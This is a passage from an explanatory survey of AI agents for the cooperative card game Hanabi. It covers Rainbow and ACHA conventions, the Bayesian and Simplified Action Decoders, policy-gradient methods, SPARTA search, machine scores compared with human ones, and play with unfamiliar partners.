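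Oddly, ACHA did better with four players than with three. Bard and colleagues think its runs for two, three and five players got stuck in a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change can improve even though much better policies exist. Evolutionary tuning makes it hard to see how often this happens, so they also trained 50 two-player agents separately. About a third scored below 15 points and no longer seemed to be improving.

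Agents from different training runs developed different conventions, even when their scores were similar. In one run, any colour hint meant that the partner could probably discard their fourth card, and the partner did so about 40% of the time. In another, the choice of colour indicated which card the partner should play.

Separate runs of Rainbow, by contrast, ended up with nearly the same mediocre strategy. They rarely gave colour hints and mostly used rank hints to say that the partner's newest card was playable. Bard and colleagues suggest two reasons. One is that Rainbow agents remember only one action, so they have far fewer possible strategies. The other is that every Rainbow agent lost nearly all its games early in training, so all of them may have begun the useful part of their learning from the same estimate, that every move is worth about zero.

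### A belief that everyone shares

Rainbow and ACHA had to learn by trial and error what a partner's choice of hint implied beyond its literal content. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song et al., 2019) introduced an agent that calculates these implications.

The obvious way to do this leads to an endless regress. Barry's reading of a hint depends on what Alice believes, which depends on what she thinks Barry believes, and so on. The Bayesian Action Decoder, or BAD, avoids the regress with a public belief, the probability distribution over hidden cards that follows from what all players have observed:

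$$B_t = P(f^{\text{pri}}_t \mid f^{\text{pub}}_{\le t}).$$

Here $f^{\text{pri}}_t$ is the cards that at least one player cannot see, and $f^{\text{pub}}_{\le t}$ is everything public up to turn $t$, such as hints, plays and discards. Every player can compute $B_t$ independently and get the same result, so nobody has to guess how the others interpret the public evidence.

A player who acted only on the public belief would waste what they can see in their partner's hand. BAD solves this with an idea that Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis published in 2013. Imagine a coach who can see the table but nobody's cards. The coach cannot tell Alice which move is best for the hand in front of her, but can give her an instruction for every hand she might be looking at. Foerster and colleagues call this coach the public agent. Each turn then has four steps:

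1. All the players calculate the public belief.
2. The public agent uses it to choose a map $\hat\pi$, which assigns one move to each hand the acting player might see.
3. The acting player looks up the hand they actually see and makes the move listed for it.
4. Everyone sees the move, rules out each hand for which the map listed a different one, and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

If $f$ is a hand that the acting player might be looking at and $u$ is the move they made, the last step is

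$$P(f \mid u, B_t, \hat\pi) = \frac{\mathbb{1}[\hat\pi(f) = u]\; P(f \mid B_t)}{\sum_{g} \mathbb{1}[\hat\pi(g) = u]\; P(g \mid B_t)},$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over all possible hands $g$.

Suppose everyone knows that Barry's newest card is either a white 1 or a white 4, with equal odds, and that only the 1 would fit. Everyone also knows that Barry has a yellow card elsewhere in his hand. Alice can see which white card it is. The public agent chooses this map for her:

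| If Barry's newest card is | Alice should |
|---|---|
| White 1 | Give a yellow hint |
| White 4 | Discard |

Alice gives the yellow hint. Its literal content doesn't help Barry decide between the two white cards, but the map would have had Alice discard if he held the 4. The probability of the 1 therefore becomes

$$\frac{1 \times 0.5}{1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1,$$

and Barry can safely play the card. If Alice had discarded instead, he would have known that it was the 4. If the map had listed the same move in both rows, her move would have told him nothing.

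Using whole maps also helps with learning, because a new hint no longer seems worthless just because the partner doesn't understand it. In BAD, the public agent draws maps at random during training, and all players share the random seed, so they draw the same map and try a new convention together. Alice's move is fixed for any given map, so Barry can still decode it.

### Making the calculation manageable

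The exact public belief is far too large to store. Even with two players, Foerster and colleagues count $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ possible combinations of hands at the start of the game. BAD therefore keeps a separate distribution for each card. For the card in position $i$, the probability that it is card $f$ starts from

$$B(f[i]) \propto C(f) \times H(f[i]) \times L(f[i]).$$

- $C(f)$ is the number of copies of $f$ that have not yet appeared in public.
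- $H(f[i])$ is 1 if the literal content of past hints allows $f$ in that position, and 0 if it does not.
- $L(f[i])$ measures how well $f$ in that position would explain the moves that players have made.

The last factor, $L(f[i])$, contains the conventions. After each move, BAD draws thousands of possible hands from the current belief (3,000 in training and 20,000 in the final test). It takes the sampled hands with $f$ in position $i$ and multiplies $L(f[i])$ by the share of them for which the map would have produced the observed move. It then repeatedly adjusts all the distributions to account for copies that are probably in other positions.

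Treating cards separately loses information about how they are related. If everyone knows that exactly one of Barry's two newest cards is the blue 5, but not which one, BAD can record a 50% chance for each card. Treating those chances as independent would give a 25% chance that both cards are the blue 5 and a 25% chance that neither is, although both outcomes are impossible. The adjustment for copies reduces such errors but does not remove them.

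The maps need a similar shortcut, because the number of possible maps grows exponentially with the number of possible hands. BAD's network gives the probability of each move for one hand at a time instead of scoring whole maps. The players then use the shared seed to turn these probabilities into a single map, with one move for each hand.

### What BAD achieved

After 16.3 billion turns of training, the best BAD agent played 100,000 two-player test games. It averaged 23.92 points with strict scoring and got a perfect score in 58.6% of them. Both figures were higher than those of any hand-written program for two players. With partial scoring, which was used in its training, BAD averaged 24.17.

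Foerster and colleagues also trained recurrent agents that received the public belief without the factor $L$, and so had to learn what moves implied. With partial scoring, the better version averaged 23.92 points, with 47.5% perfect games. The agents that calculated these implications explicitly averaged only a quarter of a point more, but their share of perfect games was 11 percentage points higher. The networks differed in other ways too, so the calculation may not explain the whole improvement.

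Players in BAD's games conveyed much of their information through conventions. Considering why players made their moves left about 40% less uncertainty about the hidden cards than using only literal hints and card counting. The clearest convention was that a red or yellow hint meant "play your newest card", and the partner did so on the next turn more than 80% of the time. This is useful because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn. All the best agents reserved two colours for this message. BAD also sometimes misplayed a card deliberately to inform its partner.

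David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, studied a small number of BAD's games. By default, BAD discards its newest card, whereas people usually discard their oldest. It protects a new 5 or the last copy of a card so reliably that its partner can infer from any other move that the newest card is neither. Wu found most of the hints sensible and explainable in human terms, although nothing in the training required this. He judged BAD very strong early in the game but saw small mistakes near the end. In one nearly won game, it gave a hint that made its partner's belief less accurate, and the partner then discarded a useful 4. Wu guessed that BAD had not finished learning this stage of the game because late mistakes lower the average score so little.

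### How random moves blur a signal

Most learning agents explore more simply than BAD does. They usually make the move with the highest estimated value (the greedy action), but with some probability $\varepsilon$ they choose a move at random. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) showed that these random moves make it harder for partners to learn what a move means.

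Take the earlier example again, and suppose that Alice has only two possible moves, the yellow hint and the discard. With probability 20% she now picks between them at random, with equal odds. The chance that she makes a particular move $u$ is

$$P(u \mid f) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,\mathbb{1}[u = u^*(f)] + \frac{\varepsilon}{|U|},$$

where $u^*(f)$ is her greedy action when she sees hand $f$ and $|U|$ is the number of possible moves. If Barry has the white 1, she gives the yellow hint with probability $0.8 + 0.2/2 = 0.9$. If he has the white 4, she gives it by accident with probability $0.1$. After a yellow hint, Barry's probability for the 1 is

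$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = 0.9.$$

If Alice sometimes moves at random during training, her partner can't be certain what a move signals, however well he knows her policy. The problem is worse for signals that players seldom need. With 20 possible moves and a 20% chance of a random one, a move reserved for a situation that comes up 5% of the time would leave her partner only 81% certain that the situation had occurred. Partners then have less reason to respond to the signal, so sending it brings less reward, and the convention may never develop. Bard and colleagues dealt with this by switching off the Rainbow agent's random moves after a short initial phase, which also ended that form of exploration.

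Hu and Foerster's agent, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), keeps the random moves, but during training it also tells the partner which move the player would have made without the randomness, called the greedy action. Only the move actually made changes the game. If Alice would have given the yellow hint but chance makes her discard, Barry sees the discard and the team gets its token back, but he also learns that her greedy action was the hint. Since she would choose that hint only if he had the white 1, he is certain that he has it.

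Players could not pass each other this extra information in a real game, but they don't need to, because random moves stop after training and Alice's move is then always her greedy action. SAD is also simpler than BAD because it has no explicit public belief. Instead, a recurrent network must learn what to remember about past moves.

Hu and Foerster first tried the idea in a small two-player game in which each player has one of two possible cards, and the second player sees the first player's move but not their card. Players can get 8 points without communicating and 10 if the first player's move reveals the card. Ordinary Q-learning averaged about 9.5 points, and adding the greedy action raised the average to 9.97.

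### SAD's scores and the card-prediction task

In full Hanabi, Hu and Foerster compared SAD with two simpler methods that used the same kind of network. Independent Q-learning treats the partner as part of the environment. Value decomposition trains the players together by representing the value of the team's moves as the sum of one value per player. Hu and Foerster also tested SAD with an auxiliary task, in which the network learned to predict hidden information about the player's own cards. This task earns no points, but it encourages the network to extract information from its partner's moves.

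The researchers trained each method 13 times for each team size. The table gives the best run's average score and share of perfect games.

| Method | Two players | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 23.97 (50.5%) | 23.69 (40.3%) | 22.76 (19.4%) | 21.29 (4.9%) |
| Value decomposition | 23.96 (50.3%) | 23.99 (50.4%) | 23.79 (38.9%) | 21.80 (5.0%) |
| SAD | 24.01 (52.4%) | 23.93 (48.1%) | 23.81 (41.5%) | 23.01 (13.9%) |
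| SAD with card prediction | 24.08 (56.1%) | 23.81 (49.7%) | 23.47 (33.9%) | 22.25 (7.3%) |

Card prediction helped with two players but lowered the average score for every larger team. The averages over all 13 runs followed the same pattern, dropping by about half a point with four players and slightly more with five. Hu and Foerster did not explain why.

SAD beat ACHA by more than six points with five players. Most of this improvement came from something other than the greedy action, since independent Q-learning, which lacks it, already beat ACHA by about 4.5 points. Independent Q-learning also had a slightly higher two-player average than BAD, although BAD had trained for a different scoring rule and still had more perfect games. Hu and Foerster's training set-up probably explains much of independent Q-learning's strength. The set-up ran 6,400 games at once on a single machine with two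 graphics processors, and concentrated on the games from which the network had most to learn.

The greedy action helped most in the largest team, five players, where it raised the average score over 13 runs from 21.18 with value decomposition to 22.06, and the average share of perfect games from 2.3% to 7.2%. With three players it made no real difference. Scores for three to five players were still rising after 72 hours of training, so these figures are not the method's limit.

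### Policy gradients and faster software

Later researchers got similar or better results without any mechanism for decoding a partner's moves. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) tested proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. In one version, IPPO, the critic receives only the information available to the player. In the other, MAPPO, it also receives the player's own cards during training, which gives it a better basis for judging moves. The actor, which chooses the moves, never receives those cards, so the finished agent plays by the normal rules.

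After up to 10 billion turns of training, MAPPO's runs averaged 23.89 points with two players, 23.77 with three, 23.57 with four and 23.04 with five. These averages are slightly higher than SAD's with two to four players and a full point higher with five. IPPO did as well as MAPPO with two players but averaged only 20.75 with five, so access to the hidden cards during training seems to matter more as the team grows. The MAPPO paper concludes that MAPPO can play well "despite not explicitly modeling" the intent behind other players' actions.

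Grooten and colleagues found that an older, simpler policy-gradient method scored 23.72 points to PPO's 20.66 in a two-player version of Hanabi where everyone can see their own cards. Their result therefore concerns learning to play well in general, not learning to communicate. Strict scoring also made learning difficult, because early in training the agents lost all their lives in every game and scored 0, even after they had learned to play several cards correctly. They then went through a phase of playing hardly any cards before they learned when the risk was worth taking.

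Training has also become much faster. *JaxMARL* (2023) includes a version of Hanabi that runs thousands of games in parallel on a graphics processor. With random moves, it handles about 5 million turns per second across 10,000 games, compared with 2,100 for a single game in the original software. At that speed, ACHA's 20 billion turns would take little more than an hour, excluding the time needed for learning. A complete PPO training run took 450 minutes, and IPPO averaged 24.18 points, 1.45 more than ACHA in the two-player game. The developers checked the new software by replaying 10,000 recorded sequences of moves, and got the same states and scores as in the original.

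*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduced PQN, a simpler version of Q-learning. Most modern versions learn from a large store of past games, which can fill a graphics processor's memory when there are several players. PQN instead learns from many games as they are played in parallel, and it keeps its estimates stable by normalising the values inside the network. It reached about 24 points in two-player Hanabi and needed fewer turns of training than MAPPO.

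All these methods still need far more practice than people do. According to *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), a study of language models, these methods usually need tens of millions of games.

Most learned agents can also play with only one team size, because the length of the observation and the list of possible moves change with the number of players. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) avoids this by describing both in words. Its agent, R3D2, uses a small language model to turn the situation and each move (for example, "reveal blue 2") into lists of numbers, which it combines to estimate the move's value. It can evaluate hints to additional players in the same way. One version trained on all four team sizes at once played competitively at each, with no more training than the versions that specialised in one.

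### The best learned scores to date

The highest scores now come from agents that learn through self-play and also search for better moves during the game. The leading example is Ataraxos, which Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. They developed its methods mainly for the board game Stratego. Early in training, Ataraxos changes its policy in large steps, while a strong penalty keeps the learning from cycling. Later it takes smaller steps under a weaker penalty. Sokota and colleagues report record scores for every team size. With two players, they used about a hundredth of the computing power needed for the previous record.

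The best runs of three agents that do not search had these averages.

| Agent | Two players | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 24.01 | 23.93 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| IPPO | 24.19 | 23.87 | 23.06 | 22.54 |
| MAPPO | 24.23 | 24.01 | 23.71 | 23.16 |

Hand-written codes kept their lead longer in larger teams. In 2022, Grooten and colleagues still listed WTFWThat, with search added, as the best program for three, four and five players, with scores of 24.83, 24.96 and 24.94 points.

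Without search, the best two-player score has risen by only about 0.3 points since BAD. Plain independent Q-learning now produces policies good enough that *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) used one as the starting point for a search method, calling it "already extremely strong".

### Models of minds or a joint code

Foerster and colleagues describe BAD's belief update as closely related to theory of mind. It does resemble it, because Barry interprets Alice's hint by considering what she would have done if he had held a different card. But theory of mind also involves working out what another person believes and intends, which BAD never has to do. Barry already has Alice's policy for the turn, which maps each hand he might hold to the move she would make, so he only has to infer which cards he holds. The exact update cannot account for Alice following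 a different policy. If she made a move that the policy did not list for any possible hand, the update would rule out every hand and end in a division of zero by zero.

It is harder to tell whether SAD, MAPPO and the other recurrent agents use theory of mind, because nobody specified what their networks should represent. Their high self-play scores are not enough to show that they do, since hat-guessing programs also score highly when playing with copies of themselves.

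Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels*, deliberately chose a code because, they argue, inferring a partner's intentions is demanding and often inaccurate. In their method, an agent decides whether to send a message and what it should be, and a fixed table converts the message into a hint. The other players use the same table to decode it. In one version, the agents first learn over a direct channel what is worth saying, and a hat-guessing code then packs those messages into hints. The method averaged 24.91 points, compared with 23.81 for the best earlier learning method they cite, which matches SAD's best four-player run. The researchers supplied the table, and SAD had no such help. Still, the result shows that learning agents, like the hand-written hat-guessing programs, can come close to a perfect score without inferring intentions.

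Scores with unfamiliar partners give some evidence that ordinary self-play also produces codes. In *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination* (2022), two separately trained MAPPO agents scored 23.99 and 23.41 with their own copies but only 15 to 16 with each other. This fits the idea of a joint code but isn't conclusive, because two people who had each practised a different private system would also struggle in their first game together. A high score wouldn't prove much either, because two Rainbow agents might play well together simply because they had learned the same strategy.

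A better test would separate what is true of the game from what the partner knows about it. In normal self-play the two rarely differ, because everyone sees every hint. A tester could hide one hint from Barry and let his partner, Alice, know that he had missed it. If she tracks his beliefs, she should repeat the hint, or at least stop expecting him to play the card. If she has only learned a code, she should act as though he had seen it. Psychologists use a similar method, the false-belief task, to study theory of mind in children. Existing agents have no input that could tell them what a partner missed, so researchers would first have to train agents that do, and keep the test situations out of the training games. Failure could mean only that the situation was too unfamiliar, but success at the first attempt would be hard to explain as a memorised code.

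Another test would change what the partner's hints mean. Suppose Barry has learned that a yellow hint means "play your newest card", but his new partner consistently uses it to mean "discard your newest card". The test would check whether Barry stops playing the card after watching a few games, without further training. The new convention should be one that never came up in training, because otherwise an agent could pass this part by recognising a code it had met before. It would be more revealing to check whether Barry also draws conclusions he has not seen demonstrated. For example, if his partner has a clear chance to give the yellow hint and does something else, Barry should suspect that his newest card is worth keeping.

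## Search during play

An agent that relies only on training responds to each situation in a fixed way. It can often find a better move if, before each turn, it simulates what might happen next. Bard and colleagues had noticed that people play Hanabi somewhat like this, starting from a convention, assuming that their partners will follow it, and looking for the best move on that assumption. In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games*, Lerer, Hu and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into a method called SPARTA (Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents). SPARTA starts from a blueprint policy, which the team has agreed on and would follow without search. The blueprint can be a hand-written program such as SmartBot or an agent trained through self-play such as SAD.

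### One player searches

In the simplest version, one player searches and the others always follow the blueprint. Suppose Alice searches and Barry is her only partner.

1. Alice lists every hand she could be holding, with its probability. The cards she can see determine the starting probabilities, and hints rule out some of the hands.
2. When Barry moves, Alice works out what the blueprint would have had him do for each hand on her list. She removes every hand for which the answer differs from his actual move, and rescales the remaining probabilities.
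3. On her own turn, she draws hands at random from the list. For each legal move, she simulates the rest of the game many times, with both players following the blueprint after that move.
4. She chooses the move with the highest average final score, unless it beats the blueprint's move by 0.05 points or less. In that case she follows the blueprint.

The update in step 2 is the same as BAD's, with the blueprint in place of the map. If $B(h)$ is the resulting probability that Alice holds hand $h$, and $\pi_b$ is the blueprint, the value of a move $a$ is

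$$Q(a) = \sum_{h} B(h)\; \mathbb{E}[\,\text{final score} \mid h, a, \pi_b\,],$$

and the simulations estimate this value.

For example, suppose Alice's newest card is a green 2, 3 or 4, with equal odds, and only the 2 would fit. The blueprint would have Barry give a red hint if he saw the 2 or the 3, and discard if he saw the 4. He gives the red hint, so Alice rules out the 4. Her simulations then produce these average final scores:

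| Alice's move | If the card is the 2 | If it is the 3 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play the card | 24.2 | 21.8 | 23.0 |
| Discard her oldest card | 22.8 | 22.6 | 22.7 |
| Give Barry a hint | 23.4 | 23.2 | 23.3 |

The blueprint would have her play the card, but she gives the hint because its expected score is 0.3 points higher.

Unlike BAD, SPARTA stores whole hands, so it keeps all the information about how the cards are related. A two-player game can start with nearly 10 million possible hands, few enough for a computer to list. To save time, SPARTA stops simulating a move once that move looks clearly worse than the best one. With SmartBot as the blueprint, it still simulates about 150,000 games for every game it plays.

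### Why search should not lower the score

The blueprint's own move is always one of the candidates. If Alice chooses it, her expected score is whatever the blueprint would have achieved, so the best candidate must be at least as good:

$$\max_a Q(a) \;\ge\; Q(\text{blueprint move}) = V_{\text{blueprint}}.$$

This value assumes that Alice returns to the blueprint after the move. In fact, she searches again on her next turn, which by the same argument can only maintain or raise the expected score. Barry may misread an unexpected move, but the simulations account for this because they have him respond according to the blueprint. A move that would mislead him badly therefore gets a low value.

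The argument needs exact values, and simulations only estimate them. Lerer and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting loss:

$$V_{\text{search}} - V_{\text{blueprint}} \;\ge\; -\frac{2\,T\,\Delta\,|A|}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $T$ is the largest number of turns, $\Delta$ the range of possible scores, $|A|$ the number of moves and $N$ the number of simulations per turn. The limit is very loose. With 89 turns, 25 points, 20 moves and 10,000 simulations, it allows a loss of 890 points in a game worth 25. Guaranteeing a loss of less than one point would take almost eight billion simulations per turn.

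The theorem explains why search should help, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments. Search improved every blueprint that Lerer and colleagues tested, and the average score predicted by the simulations rose steadily over the course of a game. A policy that improves on the blueprint may still not be the best one, and *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) notes that SPARTA has failure cases even in small games.

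### What happens when a partner departs from the blueprint

Suppose that Barry searches too, without telling Alice. He sees that her newest card is the green 4. Under the blueprint he would discard, but the red hint scores better in his simulations, so he gives it. Alice still assumes that he is following the blueprint, so she gives the green 4 a probability of zero. Later evidence cannot correct this, because each update multiplies that zero by another number. She now thinks the card has an even chance of fitting, but it has none. If Barry then tells her that the card is a 4, she will have ruled out every possible hand. SmartBot failed in a similar way with partners that broke its rules.

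Lerer and colleagues encountered this problem when they let both players search independently. To keep the lists from becoming empty, they had each player allow for some uncertainty about the partner's policy. One simple way to do this would be to let hands that don't match the partner's move keep a tenth of their weight. The green 4 would then have a probability of $0.1/2.1$, or about 5%, and a later hint could raise that probability.

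SmartBot, the blueprint strategy, averages 22.99 points without search. When both players searched independently and made any move that looked better than the blueprint's, the average fell to between 13.7 and 14.4. Each departure from the blueprint misleads the partner, and the average recovered when players departed only for larger expected gains. The best setting required a gain of 0.2 points and averaged 24.18, slightly below the 24.21 achieved when only one player searched. Allowing for more uncertainty about the partner lowered the score at every setting.

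### How two searching players can stay in agreement

In the multi-agent version of SPARTA, the players agree before the game on the blueprint, the search procedure and the seed for its random draws. Alice can see Barry's hand but he can't, so after she moves, he repeats her search for every hand he might have and keeps those for which it picks the move she made. Alice has to run all these searches too, so that she can reproduce Barry's reasoning later. Both players end up with a map from Barry's possible hands to Alice's moves, much like the one BAD's public agent chooses.

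Early in the game, this could mean repeating a search nearly 10 million times, so the players agree on a limit. If the number of possible hands is above the limit, only Alice continues to search, and Barry follows the blueprint. Later hints and plays reduce this number. In an example from the paper, one hint cuts it from 10 million to 100,000. Once it falls below the limit, both players run the postponed calculation and Barry can start searching too. The number depends only on public information, so they always agree on who may search.

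With a limit of 10,000 hands, the players can search on 86% of turns instead of 50%. For SmartBot, this raised the average score from 24.21 to 24.48. It also raised the number of simulated games from about 150,000 to 180 million per game played, and the computing time from about 2 core-hours to 90.

### Scores before and after search

The next table shows Lerer and colleagues' two-player results, with the share of perfect games in brackets. The limit in the last column was 2,000 hands. They trained the Q-learning agent themselves.

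| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both search in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| Q-learning | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| SAD | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

Search by one player raised SmartBot's score by 1.2 points, while two-player agents without search have gained only about 0.3 points since BAD. Search also narrowed the differences between blueprints. Without search, SmartBot scores more than a point below SAD, but when both players search, the gap is only 0.15 points.

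Search helped larger teams as well. In these games only one player searched, because the multi-agent version needs much more computation when each player can see more cards. The learned blueprints are the best from Hu and Foerster's experiments.

| Blueprint | Two players | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, no search | 24.08 | 23.99 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| Learned, with search | 24.53 | 24.61 | 24.49 | 23.91 |
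| WTFWThat, no search | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| WTFWThat, with search | 22.78 | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |

With search, the hat-guessing program WTFWThat had a perfect score in 85.9% of three-player games, 96.4% of four-player games and 95.5% of five-player games.

A network can also learn to imitate the search. Lerer and colleagues trained one on 1.3 million games in which a single player searched with SmartBot as the blueprint. It averaged 23.32 points without searching, and 24.37 when it served as the blueprint for a new search. In principle, developers could keep repeating this cycle, but it isn't guaranteed to produce the best policy. The blueprint can also be a model of human play, and *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) keeps SPARTA's moves close to such a model.

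### Faster and deeper search

Listing every possible hand would be impractical in a game with much more hidden information. *Learned Belief Search* (2021) replaces the list with a neural network that learns from the blueprint's games to predict a player's hidden cards. The network draws a hand one card at a time, basing each draw on the cards already drawn. The method also stops each simulation after 16 moves and estimates the rest of the score. It raised a blueprint's average score from 24.08 to 24.48, about 91% of the improvement from exact search, which reached 24.52. It took 47 seconds per game, compared with 215 for exact search.

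A network like this never rules out every possible hand, but it was trained only on games in which everyone followed the blueprint, so its predictions may still be wrong when a partner does something else. When both players searched independently in the same study, they averaged 24.34 points, less than when only one searched. The study also reports 24.66 points for SPARTA with a larger blueprint network, slightly above the 24.61 that researchers usually cite.

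SPARTA also misses some improvements because it changes one move at a time and assumes that everyone follows the blueprint afterwards. For example, Alice might benefit from using an unusual hint to tell Barry to play his oldest card, but only if Barry also departs from the blueprint. Checking every such pair of changes would mean comparing about $20^{20}$ joint policies. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* instead trains a copy of the blueprint network further during the game, on simulated games that start from the current position. The players adopt the new policy for their next moves only if it beats the blueprint by a set margin in 10,000 test simulations.

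The joint version trains using only public information, so each player could in principle run the training separately and get the same result. In the experiments, the program ran it once and gave the result to both players, which was simpler to build. The study compared the methods over 2,000 games each, in normal Hanabi and in a harder variant with at most two hint tokens.

| Method | Normal game | Two-hint variant |
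|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 24.23 (63.2%) | 22.99 (17.5%) |
| SPARTA, one player | 24.57 (73.9%) | 23.60 (25.9%) |
| SPARTA, both players | 24.61 (75.5%) | 23.67 (26.9%) |
| Fine-tuning, one player | 24.59 (75.1%) | 23.61 (27.9%) |
| Fine-tuning, both players | 24.62 (75.9%) | 23.76 (31.0%) |

In the normal game, joint fine-tuning's 0.01-point lead over SPARTA is well within the margin of error. The two-hint variant leaves more room for improvement, and joint fine-tuning gained almost 0.8 points over the blueprint there. Its lead of four percentage points in perfect games is unlikely to be due to chance.

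Fine-tuning is much slower, however. Single-agent SPARTA takes about 4 seconds per move on five processor cores and one graphics card. Joint fine-tuning takes 180 seconds, and the single-player version takes 69 seconds on 20 cores and two graphics cards. But searching further ahead adds little time. The single-player version takes 88 seconds to search three moves ahead, which is impractical with SPARTA.

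### Are these scores superhuman?

*Learned Belief Search* describes play at this level as "superhuman". The machine scores are higher than the averages in records of human games, but those averages depend heavily on which games the records include.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues released 1,858 two-player games from the website hanab.live. The games averaged 23.37 points, with a median of 24. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reports a strict average of only 18.5 in 425 more recent games from the same site, or 20.3 with partial scoring.

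Lost games probably explain most of the difference. The lowest score in the released games is 13, and the full collection of 101,096 two-player games contains no zeros at all, so it almost certainly leaves out games in which the team lost all its lives. The 2026 sample includes them, and its published standard deviation of 9.6 makes it possible to estimate how many there were. Let $q$ be the share of games that the team did not lose, and let $m$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the scores in those games. Then

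$$qm = 18.5, \qquad q(m^2 + s^2) = 18.5^2 + 9.6^2 \approx 434.$$

Dividing the second equation by the first gives $m + s^2/m \approx 23.5$. If $s$ is about 2, as in the other collection, $m$ is about 23.3 and $q$ is about 0.79. So the teams in the 2026 sample apparently lost about a fifth of their games and averaged about 23.3 points in the rest, almost exactly the average in the released games. The gap between strict and partial scoring implies that the lost games ended with only about nine points. Some of those teams may have deliberately lost their lives to restart, which would make the strict average understate their skill.

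Leaving out abandoned games will also make human teams look better than they are if teams often quit when a perfect score becomes impossible. Fukushima and colleagues could replay 1,475 of the 1,500 games they downloaded, and they left out 420 of these because players had abandoned them. Before the researchers removed bots, the 1,475 games included 424 perfect ones, or 29% of all the games, 40% of the completed ones and 56% of those that were neither abandoned nor lost. Some of the remaining human games were played against the clock or with altered rules.

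Unwinnable deals affect people and programs equally if both play enough random decks, but they can bias the human records if players recognise them and quit. Nobody knows how common unwinnable deals are in two-player games, so it is unclear how many of the program's imperfect games a better player could have won. In four-player games, WTFWThat with search wins 96.4% of the time, so no more than about 4% of those deals can be unwinnable.

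SPARTA with SAD scores about 1.2 points higher than the released games, even though those games leave out human losses and the program's average counts every loss as zero. It is therefore fair to say that it outscores typical pairs on hanab.live. The evidence about the best human pairs is much weaker. Lerer and colleagues found no reliable statistics and relied on conversations with very experienced players, who suggested that top pairs might win 60% to 70% of two-player games when aiming for a perfect score. The program won 75.5% while aiming for a high average score. It is probably better than the best human pairs too, but a proper test would have expert pairs play the same decks as the program, with the same goal, and count every game.

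Such claims apply only to teams whose members know each other's policies exactly. Lerer and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for robots working together in a factory or self-driving cars from a single company, but not for partners in general.

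## Simulated play with unfamiliar agents

For their 2019 proposal, Bard and colleagues also paired learned agents with unfamiliar partners. They took ten ACHA agents from separate training runs and the best Rainbow agent, and had every pair play 1,000 two-player games. The ACHA agents scored 20 points or more with copies of themselves. With other partners their scores dropped sharply, and some agents scored almost zero with all of them. The same thing happened in four-player games, where one agent joined three copies of another.

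The agents could still play, but they used different codes. Suppose Alice comes from the ACHA run that used colour hints to mark the partner's fourth card for discarding, and Barry from the one that used the choice of colour to indicate which card to play. Alice gives a red hint because Barry's fourth card is useless. In Barry's code, red might mean "play your second card", so he plays it. Later he gives Alice a green hint to tell her to play her newest card, and she discards her fourth card, which might be the last copy of a card the team needs.

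Barry's mistakes do more damage. If he plays a card with a 30% chance of fitting each time he misreads a hint, the team has about an 84% chance of losing all three lives within five misread hints. Under strict scoring, it would then also lose its whole score.

### Agents that agree by accident

Rainbow seemed to be an exception, since separate training runs produced nearly the same strategy. Canaan and colleagues trained five Rainbow agents, which averaged between 17.8 and 19.2 points with copies of themselves and between 18.3 and 19.3 with each other. One possible explanation was that Rainbow relied mainly on the literal content of hints. If so, it should also play well with simple rule-based agents.

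To find out, they rebuilt seven rule-based agents from earlier research. These agents were already good partners for each other. The table shows the two-player averages for five of them, with strict scoring. The other two were Flawed and an agent that moves at random, and no team with either of them averaged 0.2 points or more. Internal and Outer are early agents by Osawa. Unlike Outer, Internal does not keep track of what its partner already knows, so it sometimes repeats a hint.

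| | IGGI | Internal | Outer | Van den Bergh | Piers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGGI | 15.87 | 12.48 | 15.25 | 16.50 | 16.85 |
| Internal | 12.48 | 10.20 | 11.81 | 13.39 | 13.67 |
| Outer | 15.25 | 11.81 | 13.79 | 14.85 | 15.65 |
| Van den Bergh | 16.50 | 13.39 | 14.85 | 16.06 | 17.23 |
| Piers | 16.85 | 13.67 | 15.65 | 17.23 | 16.92 |

The Internal agent scores higher with any of the other four agents than with a copy of itself. These agents mostly use the literal content of hints, which is the same for every player, so a stronger partner raises the team's score.

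Rainbow agents from separate training runs played well together because they had learned the same conventions, but they did very badly with the rule-based agents. A high score among agents trained separately by the same method therefore doesn't show that they can play with unfamiliar partners.

### The competitions of 2018 and 2019

A conference on computational intelligence in games held the first Hanabi competition in 2018. The organisers, Walton-Rivers, Williams and Bartle, describe its two tracks in *The 2018 Hanabi competition*. In the mirror track, each entry played 1,000 games with copies of itself. In the mixed track, it played 7,000 games with seven other agents. Each game used only one of these agents, and copies of it filled all the remaining seats. Both tracks covered teams of two to five players and used the same 250 deck orders for every entry. An agent had 40 milliseconds per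 move and started each game with no memory of earlier ones.

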